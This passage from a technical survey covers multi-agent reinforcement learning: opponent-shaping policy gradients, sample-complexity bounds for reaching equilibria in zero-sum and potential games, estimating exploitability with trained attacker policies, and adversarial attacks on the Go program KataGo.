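where $R_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's remaining reward in the current game and $R_{\text{later}}$ is its total reward in later rounds of games. It then sums over all the actions in all $B$ games. A single action typically shifts the opponent's update by only about $1/B$, so averaging over the games instead of summing would make the effect vanish in large batches. M-FOS, an earlier method, gives too much weight to the current game, which biases its gradient.

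Each independent sample takes many games. With $M = 10$ and $B = 64$, for example, it takes 640. With a good baseline, the signal from the learner's influence and the noise in the summed estimate both stay roughly constant as the opponent's batch size $B$ grows, so the number of games needed rises roughly in proportion to $B$. Meulemans and colleagues reduce the noise with generalized advantage estimation and by averaging over several complete learning runs.

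COALA-PG needs no access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG players manipulated ordinary learners into cooperating on unfair terms. When they trained against a mixture of ordinary learners and one another, they cooperated with one another, while players trained with M-FOS defected. Without ordinary learners in the mixture, COALA-PG players also failed to cooperate, because no opponent was learning within a sample any more.

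## How many samples it takes to reach an equilibrium

With exact gradients, a regularised update such as magnetic mirror descent can settle near an equilibrium instead of circling it. A model-free learner has to estimate those gradients from play, so the number of games it needs to come within ε of an equilibrium also matters. For two-player zero-sum games, published bounds on this number range from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^{12.5}$. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a range of $10^4$ to $10^{25}$ games. The bounds differ so much partly because they are for different goals, and partly because they rest on different assumptions about the game and what the players see.

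### What counts as reaching an equilibrium

At a *stationary point*, no player's gradient gives a direction of improvement, but the players can still be far from equilibrium. In matching pennies with the sigmoid policy, two players who both show heads 99.99% of the time have gradients of only about 0.0002, yet player 2 loses almost every round. In a game with many states, a policy can also be stationary because it never reaches the states where a better action would increase the player's return. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) shows that the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria if the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and every policy has some chance of visiting every state.

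A second goal is for the *average* of the policies used during training to be near equilibrium. The cycling in matching pennies showed that this can happen even if no single policy is near equilibrium. A guarantee for the *last* policy is stronger because it covers the policies in use at each round.

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE), players can coordinate through shared randomness. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution and tells each player their own part. The distribution is a CCE if no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one action. For example, two players each choose A, B or C. Both earn 1 if they match on A or B, 0 if exactly one plays C, and −1 otherwise. If the mediator picks AA, BB or CC with equal probability, each player earns 1/3 on average, while committing to A earns 0. This distribution is a CCE, but a player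 told to play C knows that the other was told the same and would gain by switching to A. A *correlated equilibrium* (CE) also requires that no player gain by switching after hearing their recommendation, so this distribution is not a CE.

The distinction between Nash equilibria and CCEs matters less in two-player zero-sum games. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that if each player in such a game independently plays their own part of a CCE, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

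The number of samples also depends on what information the players have. With *bandit feedback*, a player sees only the reward for the action it took. Learning is *uncoupled* if the players also cannot communicate or see each other's actions. A trainer who runs both sides of a self-play game has far more information.

### Bounds for two-player zero-sum Markov games

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gave the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradients in these games. Both players run REINFORCE, and each sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. They occasionally act at random, which keeps the variance of the gradient estimates finite. The important change is that one player learns much more slowly than the other, with step sizes proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and $\varepsilon^{6}$.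 With equal constants and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the slow player's steps are a billion times smaller than the other player's.

Matching pennies shows why this stops the cycling. As before, let $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$ measure how far each player is from a fair coin. If player 1 learns slowly and leans toward heads, player 2 has time to move all the way to tails, so $y = -1$. Player 1's gradient is $y$, which pulls $x$ back toward zero. Player 1 ends up close to the equilibrium, while player 2 keeps swinging between heads and tails. The theorem therefore bounds only the slow player's exploitability, which is at most ε in expectation when averaged over training. To get a policy for the other player, we need a second run with the roles reversed.

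Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but did not try to find the best exponent. In *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022) put that number at $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$ and reduced it to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ with a different algorithm. Their algorithm alternates between using the current value estimates to approximately solve a one-shot game at each state and updating those estimates. One part of the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations and another as $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of samples $n$. Bringing both below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, which multiply to $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

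Algorithms in the other main line of work keep a table of values and explore systematically. Their bounds depend on the number of states $S$, the players' action counts $A$ and $B$, and the number of steps per episode $H$. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return can be as large as $H$, and ε is the error in that return. The bounds are given in episodes, without constants and logarithmic factors.

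*V-learning* works as follows:

1. For every state $s$ and step $h$, each player keeps a value estimate $V_h(s)$ and a separate *bandit algorithm*, a rule for choosing among actions when only the chosen action's reward is visible.
2. On the $t$-th visit, the bandit algorithm picks an action, and the player observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. The player updates its estimate to $(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t)$, where $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$ and $\beta_t$ is a bonus for rarely visited states.
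4. The bandit algorithm treats $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ as the payoff of the action.
5. After training, the final policy chooses a past visit at random, plays as the learner did then, and continues in the same way from the next state.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) first proved that this approach needs about $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) improved the bound to $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. (The bound in *V-Learning* uses the larger of $A$ and $B$ instead of their sum, which differs by at most a factor of two.) Both bounds depend on $A+B$ rather than $AB$ because neither player keeps values for pairs of actions.

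*Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) obtained $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ with an algorithm that does keep a value for every pair. In earlier algorithms of this kind, the value estimates for later steps kept improving, so most old data referred to outdated targets and only about the latest $1/H$ of the data was useful. The new algorithm fixes a fairly accurate reference value and estimates its average from all the data. It then needs recent data only for the small difference between the reference and the current estimate.

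In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For a game with 1,000 states, 10 steps and 10 actions per player, with ε = 0.1 (1% of the largest possible return), this lower bound is $2\times10^9$ episodes, ignoring constants. V-learning's upper bound is $2\times10^{11}$, and that of Feng and colleagues is $10^{10}$. V-learning has the smaller upper bound only when $AB > H^2(A+B)$, which with 10 steps means more than 200 actions per player.

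| Result | Samples | What the players see | Output | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$ | State, own action and reward | Slow player's policies, on average | Starting positions cover the game |
| Zhao and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Everything (central training) | One player's policy | Restarts, and policies built from known features |
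| Jin and colleagues | $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | State, own action and reward | History-dependent policies | Small enough for a table |
| Feng and colleagues | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Both players' actions | A pair of policies | Small enough for a table |
| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | Any | Any | Worst-case game |

The exponents alone do not give a fair ranking, because V-learning's exploration bonuses lead it to states that are hard to reach, while ordinary policy gradients have no such mechanism. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore include a *mismatch coefficient* in their bound, which compares how often a state is reached when the opponent best-responds with how often games start there. If every game starts from the same position, as in chess, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. They also assume that the game has some chance of ending at every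 step.

Zhao and colleagues object that this last assumption is non-standard and hard to check. Their own condition limits how strongly any sequence of policies can concentrate on a few states. Neither set of conditions implies the other in general, and Daskalakis and colleagues construct a five-state game where their coefficient is finite but a standard coefficient that covers all pairs of policies is infinite. Under their assumptions, Zhao and colleagues can handle large state spaces, because the number of samples needed to learn their policies depends on the number of features instead of on $S$.

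A simulator that can start from any state and joint action removes the exploration problem, but the number of samples needed can still scale with the product $AB$. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove that this scaling is unavoidable if the learner collects its data before it knows the rewards. If it knows the rewards while sampling, the lower bound scales with $A+B$ instead, because the learner can concentrate its samples on the joint actions that matter for the equilibrium.

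### Why a good last policy costs more

Recent work on matrix games, in which each player acts once in a single state, has measured how many more samples learning takes when the players must play well throughout. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best possible rates. The error is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, and the last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

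| What the guarantee covers | Error after $t$ rounds | Rounds for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy, own reward only | $t^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
| Last policy in expectation, own reward only | $t^{-1/3}$ | $10^6$ |
| Last policy with high probability, own reward only | $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Last policy with high probability, opponent's actions visible | $t^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) derives the lower bounds using a game with two actions per player. The row player loses 1 with the probability shown and 0 otherwise, and the column player tries to maximize that loss.

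| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3 - \Delta$ | $1/3 + \Delta$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Suppose the players know that Δ is either 0.01 or −0.01. The column player should mix evenly in both cases. The row player should play row 1 with probability 0.515 in the first case and 0.485 in the second. If it uses the mix for the wrong case, it is exploitable by about 0.01.

The row player has to learn which case holds from its losses. If the column player chooses column 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$, the average loss from row 1 is $1/2 + \delta/3 - 2\delta\Delta$, so the two cases differ by $4\delta|\Delta|$. As the column player approaches its equilibrium policy, $\delta = 0$, this difference shrinks to zero and the row player can learn less from its losses.

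If the column player always chose column 1, the difference would be 0.02, and about 625 plays of row 1 would reduce the standard error to that size. But the column player would then be highly exploitable. Keeping its exploitability near 0.01 requires $\delta$ to be at most about 0.03. The difference is then 0.0012, so the row player needs about 170,000 plays.

In general, distinguishing the cases takes about $1/(\delta\Delta)^2$ rounds. If both $\delta$ and $\Delta$ have to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, this becomes $\varepsilon^{-4}$, which corresponds to the $t^{-1/4}$ rate. A guarantee in expectation takes fewer rounds because it permits a few very bad ones. The column player can choose column 1 with probability 1 in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, which adds only about $\varepsilon$ to the expected error. These rounds are informative enough that the row player needs only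 about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ of them, or $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds in total.

The 2025 paper reaches the $t^{-1/3}$ rate with an algorithm that alternates between exploring and playing its best current estimate. Both players have to explore in the same rounds, so they coordinate mildly by sharing a random number at the start. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to reach $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability at every round without coordination or a preset number of rounds. The first high-probability rate for this problem, from 2023, was $t^{-1/8}$, or $10^{16}$ rounds at ε = 0.01. Hait and colleagues list a later rate of $t^{-1/5}$, or $10^{10}$ rounds.

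The algorithm is a form of mirror descent with a *log-barrier* penalty, $-\sum_a \log \mu(a)$, where $\mu(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. A player who sees only its own reward estimates an action's average loss by dividing the observed loss by $\mu(a)$, so the estimate has very high variance for rare actions. The log-barrier grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, and it makes the policy move in small steps where probabilities are small, which bounds the effect of each noisy estimate. The penalty's strength falls roughly as $t^{-1/4}$, so the policies approach the true equilibrium instead of a regularised one.

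The figure of $10^8$ rounds illustrates the scaling with ε and is not a prediction for any particular game. The lower bound is $t^{-1/4}/236$, which is already below 0.01 in the first round, so the theorem places no restriction on learning at ε = 0.01. For a game with two actions per player and 95% confidence, the upper bound falls below 0.01 only after more than $10^{18}$ rounds, even if its main constant is 1, and the proof requires that constant to be large. Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that the constants would be reasonable in practice.

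The slower rates also apply only if the players have to play well while they learn. A learner that can explore freely and produce one policy at the end still achieves $t^{-1/2}$. Game-playing programs are usually trained this way in simulation, where losing practice games does no harm. The standard choice for the final policy is the average of all the earlier ones.

### Seeing the opponent's actions, and adding states

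If the row player can see which column the opponent chose, it can estimate each entry of the table directly. In the example above, the loss for row 1 and column 1 differs by 0.02 between the two cases, no matter how evenly the column player mixes. Hait and colleagues use this information to achieve the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for the last policy. Their algorithm keeps its policy fixed for periods that double in length. At the start of each period, it estimates the game from the previous period's data and solves it with a log-barrier penalty.

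Even with this information, a learner cannot discard actions that look bad, as it could in a single-player problem. Hait and colleagues give a three-action example in which a learner can judge a nearly optimal pair of actions only by trying two very bad pairs. If it eliminates those pairs early, it can never check the good one. The log-barrier keeps every action in at least occasional use.

Markov games are harder because the value of an action depends on later play and some states come up rarely. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the $t^{-1/4}$ rate to Markov games. The best earlier guarantee for every round required slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-9}$ samples. The algorithm holds its value estimates fixed until every state has supplied at least one new sample, then changes them by a limited amount. This prevents the learning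 target at a rarely visited state from moving several times between visits.

The main assumption is that, whatever policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most $L$ steps. This excludes games where a player can permanently avoid part of the game. The number of samples is proportional to

$$\frac{(A+B)^4\,(L+1)}{(1-\gamma)^9\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

For a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the term $(1-\gamma)^{-9}$ alone is $10^{18}$. The result establishes the rate at which the error can shrink with $t$ under these conditions, but the number of samples it implies is far from practical.

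Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, report a faster rate, $\varepsilon^{-2}$, for players who see only their own rewards. This is consistent with the lower bound because their guarantee holds only up to a *smoothing bias*. The players choose actions with a softmax rule at a fixed temperature, so they approach a smoothed equilibrium instead of an exact one. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but can make some actions extremely rare. With two actions, estimated payoffs of −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, a player would choose the worse action about twice in a billion rounds.

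### More than two players

A learner that estimates the whole game needs data on every joint action. With ten players and ten actions each, there are $10^{10}$ joint actions in every state. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier method that needs about $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A_i$ is the number of actions for player $i$. The product grows exponentially with the number of players, which researchers call the *curse of multiagents*.

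With V-learning, the largest action count, $A_{\max}$, replaces the product. A game with one state illustrates why. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Standard bandit algorithms keep the average regret after $t$ rounds to about $\sqrt{A_i/t}$, whatever the other players do, so it falls below ε after about $A_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. All the players learn from the same rounds, so the player with the most actions determines the total. Once every player's average regret is at most ε, a mediator can produce an ε-CCE by drawing a past round at random and recommending its joint action. This works because a player's average regret is the most it could gain on average by ignoring the recommendations and always playing one action.

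This argument does not carry over directly to games with many states. Bai and colleagues prove that learning a best response to an opponent with memory can be as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so no known efficient algorithm has low regret over whole policies. V-learning avoids this difficulty by running a separate bandit algorithm at each state and step. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in about $H^5SA_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and a correlated equilibrium in about $H^5SA_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$.

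The bounds do not extend to Nash equilibria in general games with several players, or even with two players whose interests are not exactly opposed. Computing such an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even when the payoffs are known, so more samples would not remove the obstacle.

A CCE also has practical drawbacks. The players need shared randomness to use it, and V-learning's version depends on the history of play. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives $H^6S^2A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ as the best bound then known for a CCE that depends only on the current state. For large state spaces, some methods replace the table with $d$ features per player, but their bounds again grow polynomially with the number of players, $N$. In the comparison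 by Fan and colleagues, the bound grows as $N^4$ if the learner can only play episodes from the start, and as $N^2$ if it can also return to any state it has already visited.

### Policy gradients in Markov potential games

Ordinary policy gradients do approach a Nash equilibrium in one large class of games with many players, called *Markov potential games*. In these games, there is a single function Φ of all the players' policies such that whenever one player changes its policy, Φ and that player's expected return change by the same amount. The simplest case is a team that shares one reward, where Φ is the expected return.

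Matching pennies has no potential function Φ. Starting from heads–heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, then player 1 gains 2 by switching to tails. Two more switches, each gaining 2 for the player who switches, bring them back to heads–heads. Φ would have to rise by 8 and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. In a potential game, all the players' gradients point uphill on the same function, so small enough steps cannot cycle. Chen and colleagues say that zero-sum games are harder to analyse because they lack a ready-made function of this kind.

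A one-state game with two actions per player shows how the number of samples needed depends on $N$. Let $x_i$ run from −1 to 1 as player $i$ moves from always choosing one action to always choosing the other, and let Φ lie between 0 and 1.

1. A change in one player's $x_j$ can change another player's gradient by at most half as much. With $N$ players, the curvature of Φ is therefore at most $(N-1)/2$.
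2. Gradient steps of size $2/(N-1)$ raise Φ by at least $g^2/(N-1)$ each, where $g$ is the length of all the players' gradients combined.
3. Since Φ can rise by at most 1, $g$ falls to ε within $(N-1)/\varepsilon^2$ steps. No player can then gain more than 2ε by deviating.
4. If the players estimate their gradients from games, and each player's estimate has variance $v$, keeping the combined error near ε takes about $Nv/\varepsilon^2$ games per step.

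The total is about $N^2v/\varepsilon^4$ games, ignoring constants and the special handling needed when a probability reaches 0 or 1. If a policy is nearly deterministic, the variance $v$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon$ even with some forced exploration, which raises the total to about $N^2/\varepsilon^5$. The variance need not grow with the number of players $N$ if the range of rewards stays the same. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* gives a bound on REINFORCE's variance that depends on a player's own number of actions, the probability of its rarest action and the chance that the game stops, but not on $N$. With several states, the total also depends on the mismatch coefficient and the length of the game.

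An ε-equilibrium can be a very poor outcome, so this polynomial growth is consistent with the exponential growth in the game from Lowe and colleagues. In that game, everyone receives 1 if all the players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. It is a potential game, but the number of times it must be played to get a useful gradient grows exponentially with $N$. If ten players all choose at random, each can gain only 1/1,024 by switching to 1 alone. They are therefore within 0.001 of an equilibrium before they have learned anything, although they would earn 1,024 times as much if they all chose 1. The CCE bounds also limit only what a player can gain alone and do not guarantee a high return.

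Outside potential games and two-player zero-sum games, the known guarantees for policy gradients are mostly local. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* proves that if the players start close enough to an equilibrium that satisfies a stability condition, they converge to it with high probability. Under a stronger version of the condition, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes. If the equilibrium is deterministic, a modified method reaches it after a finite number of episodes. The stability condition requires the players' gradients, taken together, to have a component toward the equilibrium at every nearby policy. In matching pennies, the combined gradient is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply.

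### What the bounds say about deep learning

Bai and colleagues point out that the largest version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on tens of millions of games. The board has about $10^{172}$ possible arrangements of stones, so a bound proportional to the number of states $S$ would be vastly larger. The comparison is loose, because AlphaGo Zero also used the rules of Go to search ahead, and strong play does not prove that a program is close to an equilibrium.

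Fan and Farina computed exploitability exactly, so their tests allow a closer comparison. Their smallest game had 23 million information sets, and VRPO came within about 0.1 of equilibrium in all three games after 4.1 million games of training. If information sets count as states, $S/\varepsilon^2$ for the smallest game is about 2.3 billion, even without the factors for actions and game length. The lower bound is still correct because it applies to the worst game of a given size, in which experience in one state gives no information about any other. A neural network can learn from fewer samples when similar positions should be played similarly, but these bounds don't measure that similarity, so they can't be used to calculate how many fewer.

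The exponents are also a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. Independent policy gradient has the worst exponent in the table above, but tuned policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall in the experiments by Rudolph and colleagues. Those methods use regularisation and large batches, and a single trainer runs both sides, so the $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$ theorem does not apply to them. The trainer can record both players' actions, so the $t^{-1/4}$ limit for uncoupled players does not apply either.

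The dependence on ε is more likely to carry over. Once sampling noise is the main source of error, halving the error takes at least about four times as many episodes, because no algorithm can distinguish two nearly identical games with fewer. Deep learning does not remove this requirement, and it adds sources of error that more episodes may not fix, such as a network that cannot represent the equilibrium or an optimiser that stops improving. A trained network may therefore not be near equilibrium, even if its training run used more episodes than a worst-case bound requires.

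## Estimating how exploitable a policy is

Training bounds do not show how far a particular network is from equilibrium, so researchers have to measure its exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues computed it exactly for five games, but the calculation covers every information set, which is infeasible in Go or full-size poker. In games that large, researchers estimate exploitability from play.

### A maximum instead of an average

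A policy's value against one opponent is an average, and rollouts against that opponent are enough to estimate it. Exploitability depends instead on the value of a best response, which is a maximum over all opponents:

$$b_2(\pi_1) = \max_{\pi_2} V_2(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The evaluator does not know in advance which opponent attains this maximum and has to find it before measuring anything. This is a learning problem, though an easier one than finding an equilibrium, because only one player is changing. The procedure has four steps:

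1. Freeze the policy.
2. Train an attacker against it with an ordinary reinforcement learning method such as PPO.
3. Freeze the attacker as well, play fresh rollouts between the two, and average the attacker's returns.
4. Repeat this from the other seat and add the two averages.

The sum of the trained attacker's average returns in the two seats estimates NashConv. In a zero-sum game, the seats' equilibrium values cancel in this sum, so the evaluator does not need to know them. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the trained attacker an *approximate best response*.

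### Two errors in opposite directions

An undertrained attacker gives too low an estimate of exploitability. In matching pennies, if player 1 shows heads with probability 0.8, an attacker that always shows tails earns 0.6 per game on average. If its training stops while it still shows heads 10% of the time, it earns only 0.48. Playing more games in the third step would measure the 0.48 more precisely but would not bring it closer to 0.6.

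Evaluators often train several attackers and keep the best, which brings the estimate closer to the true maximum. But if they use the same games to choose the attacker and to measure its return, the reported return will be too high. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin, so every attacker earns 0 on average. Ten attackers play 100 games each, and each attacker's average return has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the ten averages is typically about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the policy appears to lose about 0.15 per game to an attacker that has no advantage. With 100 attackers, the apparent loss would be about 0.25. With ten attackers and 10,000 games each, it would be about 0.015.

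The two errors can also offset each other. If ten attackers all reach only 0.48 against the 0.8 policy and play 100 games each, the best result will average about 0.615. This is close to the correct answer of 0.6 only by accident, and it is no longer a lower bound.

The evaluator can correct selection bias by replaying the chosen attacker on new games, much as Rudolph and colleagues reran their best settings with new seeds. In this example, the new average would be 0.48, apart from sampling error. Undertraining has no similar remedy, because the evaluator does not know how much a better attacker would earn.

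### Testing attackers where the answer is known

Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in cases where they could calculate it exactly. Their attacker combines a neural network with a tree search, and uses the frozen policy's action probabilities to infer which hidden cards the opponent is likely to hold. The table shows some of their results, with the gains from both seats added. A2C is a standard policy gradient method. The hold'em game is a two-player version with a limited choice of bets.

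| Game | Frozen policy | Exact value | Attackers' gain | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Trained with A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc hold'em | Trained with A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Leduc hold'em | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| Hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

The share of the possible gain found varies too much between policies for a standard correction factor to work, and it also depends on the method. *Local best response*, an earlier technique designed for poker, assumes that the opponent will always call. It found 99% of the possible gain against a policy that always calls, but only 65% against random play.

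A strong general player is a poor substitute for an opponent built to exploit the policy being tested. In Leduc hold'em, a near-equilibrium program won 0.72 per game against the A2C policy, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

Training an attacker is wasteful when exploitability can be calculated exactly. In Leduc hold'em, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds, while the learned attack took 150 seconds.

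### Ten attackers for each seat

Holeček and Lisý used trained attackers to evaluate NashDreamer in two games too large for exact calculation: Battleship on a five-by-five board and 13-card Goofspiel, in which the players secretly bid cards for a series of prizes. For each frozen policy, they trained ten PPO attackers per seat for 3,000 gradient steps and then played 100,000 games with each attacker. They took the best result for each seat and added the two.

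With 64 games per gradient step, evaluating one policy this way takes about 5.8 million games. The final policies trained on only about 1.9 million real games.

The next table shows results for these final policies, averaged over ten training runs. Lower figures are better for the policy. The "best attacker" columns give the policy's worst case, and the "average attacker" columns give the mean over the ten attackers.

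| Training method | Goofspiel: best attacker | Goofspiel: average attacker | Battleship: best attacker | Battleship: average attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD in NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with replayed games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| R-NaD in NashDreamer | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

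In Goofspiel, the five methods rank in the same order whether they are judged by the best attacker or by the average. In Battleship, plain R-NaD ranks third and R-NaD in NashDreamer fourth by the best attacker, and the order of these two reverses by the average. One neighbouring pair also changes places at each of the two earlier checkpoints. All these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the least exploitable method is always the same.

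Holeček and Lisý chose the best attacker and reported its result on the same games, but with 100,000 games this inflates the estimate only slightly. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the selection adds at most about 0.005 per seat, or 0.01 in total. The gap between the best and average attackers is 0.05 to 0.08 in Goofspiel and 0.19 to 0.26 in Battleship, so it mostly reflects real differences between attackers. The larger gap in Battleship suggests that many attackers had not finished learning that game, and that even the best-attacker figures may be well below the true values.

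Holeček and Lisý also checked for attackers that had clearly failed. In matching pennies with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, player 2 already earns −0.12. A best response must earn at least as much, because the attacker could copy player 2's existing policy. An attacker that earns less has therefore not learned enough, and its result doesn't show whether the policy is safe. This happened for R-NaD in NashDreamer at the final Goofspiel checkpoint, in two of the ten training runs, but only when Holeček and Lisý averaged over attackers. The 0.093 in the table is therefore too low, while the 0.168 passes the check. The check is weak, since an attacker can pass it and still be far from a best response.

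A low estimate can also mean that a policy is hard for a particular algorithm to learn against. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that the reward of trained attackers fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, and notes that an optimal attacker might find better exploits. Using several attack algorithms reduces this risk. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for very large groups of agents, takes the best of three different attackers. The two weaker attackers gained at least 94% as much as the strongest. Such similar gains make it less likely that one algorithm failed by bad luck, although all three could still miss the same exploit.

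### Evenly matched but not equally exploitable

Ordinary matches can miss differences that attackers find, as in Littman's soccer games. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý saw no difference in head-to-head win rates between NashDreamer and the methods it was meant to improve, despite the large differences in the table.

The card-game program ByteRL beat one of China's top ten players of Hearthstone, a collectible card game. But Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, found it highly exploitable in Legends of Code and Magic, a similar game designed for AI competitions. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated their attack. The attacker's win rate peaked at 97.0% and averaged 90.1% over the last five evaluations. The average is the safer figure because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, though the attacker's strength may also have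 varied between evaluations.

Rubin then attacked two versions of a new agent that searches ahead before it moves. Closely related versions had won 50.5% and 56.6% of their games against ByteRL, so the programs were fairly evenly matched. The attackers' win rates against the new agent settled at only 61.9% and 69.3%. But Rubin ran just one attack on each program, so some of the difference could come from how well each attacker happened to learn. The 69.3% was against the version that considered more of the opponent's possible hands, but one run is not enough to tell whether that version is weaker.

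### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, whose size researchers measure in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players.

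The attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict their replies. A new attacker would have lost almost every game to the full program and learned little, so it first played early versions of KataGo. As it improved, it played later versions, and then opponents that used more search.

Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

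They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

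With more than 1,000 games, the standard error of the 95.7% win rate is only 0.6 percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain the result. The attacker also loses to human amateurs, so it is not winning because it is a better Go player. Repeating KataGo's whole training run would produce a player of equal strength, which would win about half its games against KataGo. The attacker won nearly all of its games after training with 14% as much compute, which suggests that it exploits a specific weakness.

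### New attacks on defended versions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended program, it won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

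*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in later defences. The researchers attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more of these positions. They also trained a version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The table shows the results for newly trained attackers. The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. For the original program, the table uses a later estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the 14% to 10%.

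| Program under attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
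| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

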